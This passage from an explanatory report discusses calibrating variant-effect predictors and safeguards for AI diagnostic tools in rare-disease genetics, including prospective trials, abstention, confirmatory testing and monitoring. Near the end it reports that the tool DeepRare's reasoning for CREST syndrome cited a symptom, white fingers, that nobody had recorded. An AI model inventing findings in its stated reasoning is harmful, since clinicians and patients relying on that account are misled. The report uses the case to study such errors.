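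The system also relies only partly on an unexplained answer. Although nobody can see why REVEL gave the *LZTR1* variant a score of 0.95, anyone can see how much the score contributed to the classification and what the other evidence was. Bergquist and colleagues stress that no single source of evidence can currently settle a rare variant's role in disease. A face classifier that returns only a named disorder has no set limit on how much it can influence the diagnosis.

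That limit may be loosening. ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are preparing a new standard, version 4.0, which makes the points system official. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe a pilot of the draft in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. Laboratories classified 30 variants, and for 28 of them more than 90% of the classifications fell into the same broad class. One missense variant reached "likely pathogenic" on predictive data alone, although predictive data may include more than a program's score. The third phase of the pilot began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen warns that the pilot calculator is not for clinical use, so the 2015 guidelines, with ClinGen's updates, appear to remain the working standard.

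### What calibration misses

Like LIRICAL's calculation, this one assumes that the items of evidence are independent. *OtoVCE*, which describes a system that adds an LLM's judgements to the same calculation for hearing-loss variants, acknowledges this assumption. The items often overlap. Suppose the laboratory had no information from the parents but knew that the *LZTR1* variant lay in a critical part of the protein, which also counts as moderate evidence. Adding this to the REVEL score would again give six points and a probability of 90%. But critical parts of a protein tend to stay the same across species, and predictors use that similarity, so the laboratory would be counting much of the same evidence twice. ClinGen's recommendations therefore cap the combined score for the two items at four points, so the probability stays at about 68% and the variant remains uncertain.

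Laboratories could also bias the result by trying several predictors and reporting the most alarming score. Pejaver and colleagues tell laboratories to choose one predictor before seeing any results. A clinician who asks three chatbots for a diagnosis and records the answer that matches their own makes the same mistake, and no rule prevents it.

A calibration that works on average can fail for a particular gene. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) examined *MSH2*, a gene linked to hereditary cancer, in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*. REVEL scores gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the gene's known variants with the general ranges, and for 93% with ranges calculated for *MSH2* alone.

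The estimated share of rare missense variants that are harmful also varied by gene, from almost none to 32%, with a median of 5%. If the calculation for *LZTR1* had started at 5% instead of 10%, it would have ended at 81%, below the threshold.

Only about 3% of disease genes have enough known variants for their own calibration. For the rest, Chen, Fayer and colleagues grouped parts of different proteins with similar patterns of scores. With REVEL, this method correctly identified more harmless variants than the general ranges did, but the share of harmful variants it gave evidence against was 11 percentage points lower. Developers of diagnostic tools would face the same choice with rare disorders, because there are too few patients to calibrate each disorder separately, and pooling disorders hides the differences between them.

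The known variants are also an imperfect test of a predictor, because laboratories often used predictors to classify them. To avoid this, Chen, Fayer and colleagues looked at variants that experts could classify without any predictor, across 16 genes. REVEL's gene-specific evidence matched the experts' classifications for 83% to 100% of the variants, depending on the gene.

Evidence is mixed on whether predictors of harmful variants work equally well across ancestries. *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* found that predictors performed similarly on African and European variants from ClinVar, the public database of laboratories' classifications. On variants that software had classified by the ACMG rules, the predictors detected 66% of the harmful African variants and 71% of the harmful European ones. *Benchmarking computational variant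 effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* found that predictors ranked similarly in a diverse American group and a mostly European British one. This supports choosing the same predictors for both groups, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.95 means the same thing in both.

The databases also cover some ancestries better than others. *The frequency of pathogenic variation in the All of Us cohort* found that rates of known harmful variants differ by ancestry, and suggested that gaps in the databases contribute substantially to the difference. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) write in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement, that people from under-represented groups receive uncertain results more often.

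Finally, a calibrated score applies to the variant, not the patient. Even if the *LZTR1* variant is harmful, the child may have a second disorder, or may carry only one altered copy of the gene when the disease requires two.

### Conditions other than a chain

Regulators or hospitals could require any of the following safeguards, with or without a reasoning chain:

| Condition | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
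|---|---|---|
| Prospective testing on new patients | Learned shortcuts, and clinicians who follow wrong suggestions | Errors on disorders too rare to appear in the trial |
| Calibrated confidence | Scores that overstate how often the tool is right | Errors for one disorder or ancestry that an average hides |
| Permission to give no answer | Forced guesses, including for disorders without a name | Confident mistakes |
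| Confirmatory testing | Look-alike disorders with different genetic causes | Disorders that have no decisive test, or that the chosen test doesn't cover |
| Monitoring after release | Problems that follow changes in the software, the patients or medical knowledge | Errors in patients who never receive a correct diagnosis |

A prospective test runs the tool on patients whose diagnosis nobody yet knows. If the Noonan app had learned to recognise one clinic's blue wall, its accuracy would drop when other clinics used it. A trial that also compared clinicians with and without the app could detect over-reliance on it. The RaDaR trial compared clinicians this way, but with old cases, so it could not show whether patients received better care. Even a trial of 1,000 new patients might include nobody with a particular very rare disorder.

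Whether a tool's confidence is calibrated depends on where clinicians use it. Suppose that 20% of the children in the Noonan app's original test had the syndrome, and that 89% of those who received a certain score had it. That score would multiply the odds of having the syndrome by about 32. In a general clinic where only 1 child in 200 has Noonan syndrome, the same score would mean a probability of about 14%. The app would need a rough estimate of how common the syndrome is among the clinic's patients, or it should at least warn clinicians that the 89% applies only to specialist referrals.

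Variant-effect predictors are already allowed to give no answer. Most of the 13 that Pejaver and colleagues calibrated gave no usable evidence for between 26% and 50% of rare variants. A diagnostic tool could do the same. Suppose it is right for 54 of the 60 patients for whom its confidence is high and for 14 of the other 40. Answering only when its confidence is high would avoid 26 wrong suggestions but lose 14 correct ones. That is probably worthwhile if the 40 patients without an answer go to a specialist, but if nobody looks further, 14 of them lose a useful lead.

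Confirmatory testing works only if it could prove the suggestion wrong, so it should cover look-alike disorders as well as the suggested one. Clinicians must also avoid treating an uncertain variant as confirmation. Mighton and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of reclassified uncertain variants move towards benign. They list ways to get firmer evidence, such as testing the parents, measuring an enzyme or checking how the cell reads the gene.

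Monitoring requires someone to find out the final diagnosis and compare it with the tool's suggestion. For variants, Pejaver and colleagues want laboratories to record the predictor's exact version and raw score so that later researchers can recalibrate the predictor. The same records would be useful for an LLM-based tool, since a developer can replace the underlying model without changing the tool's name. However, monitoring finds errors late, after some patients have already acted on them.

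A clinician who can read a tool's reasoning can catch some errors in an individual patient's case sooner than by relying on any of these conditions. For example, DeepRare's reasoning for CREST syndrome included white fingers, which nobody had recorded. A good trial record and a calibrated score would not have revealed that error, and a confirmatory test would have taken time.
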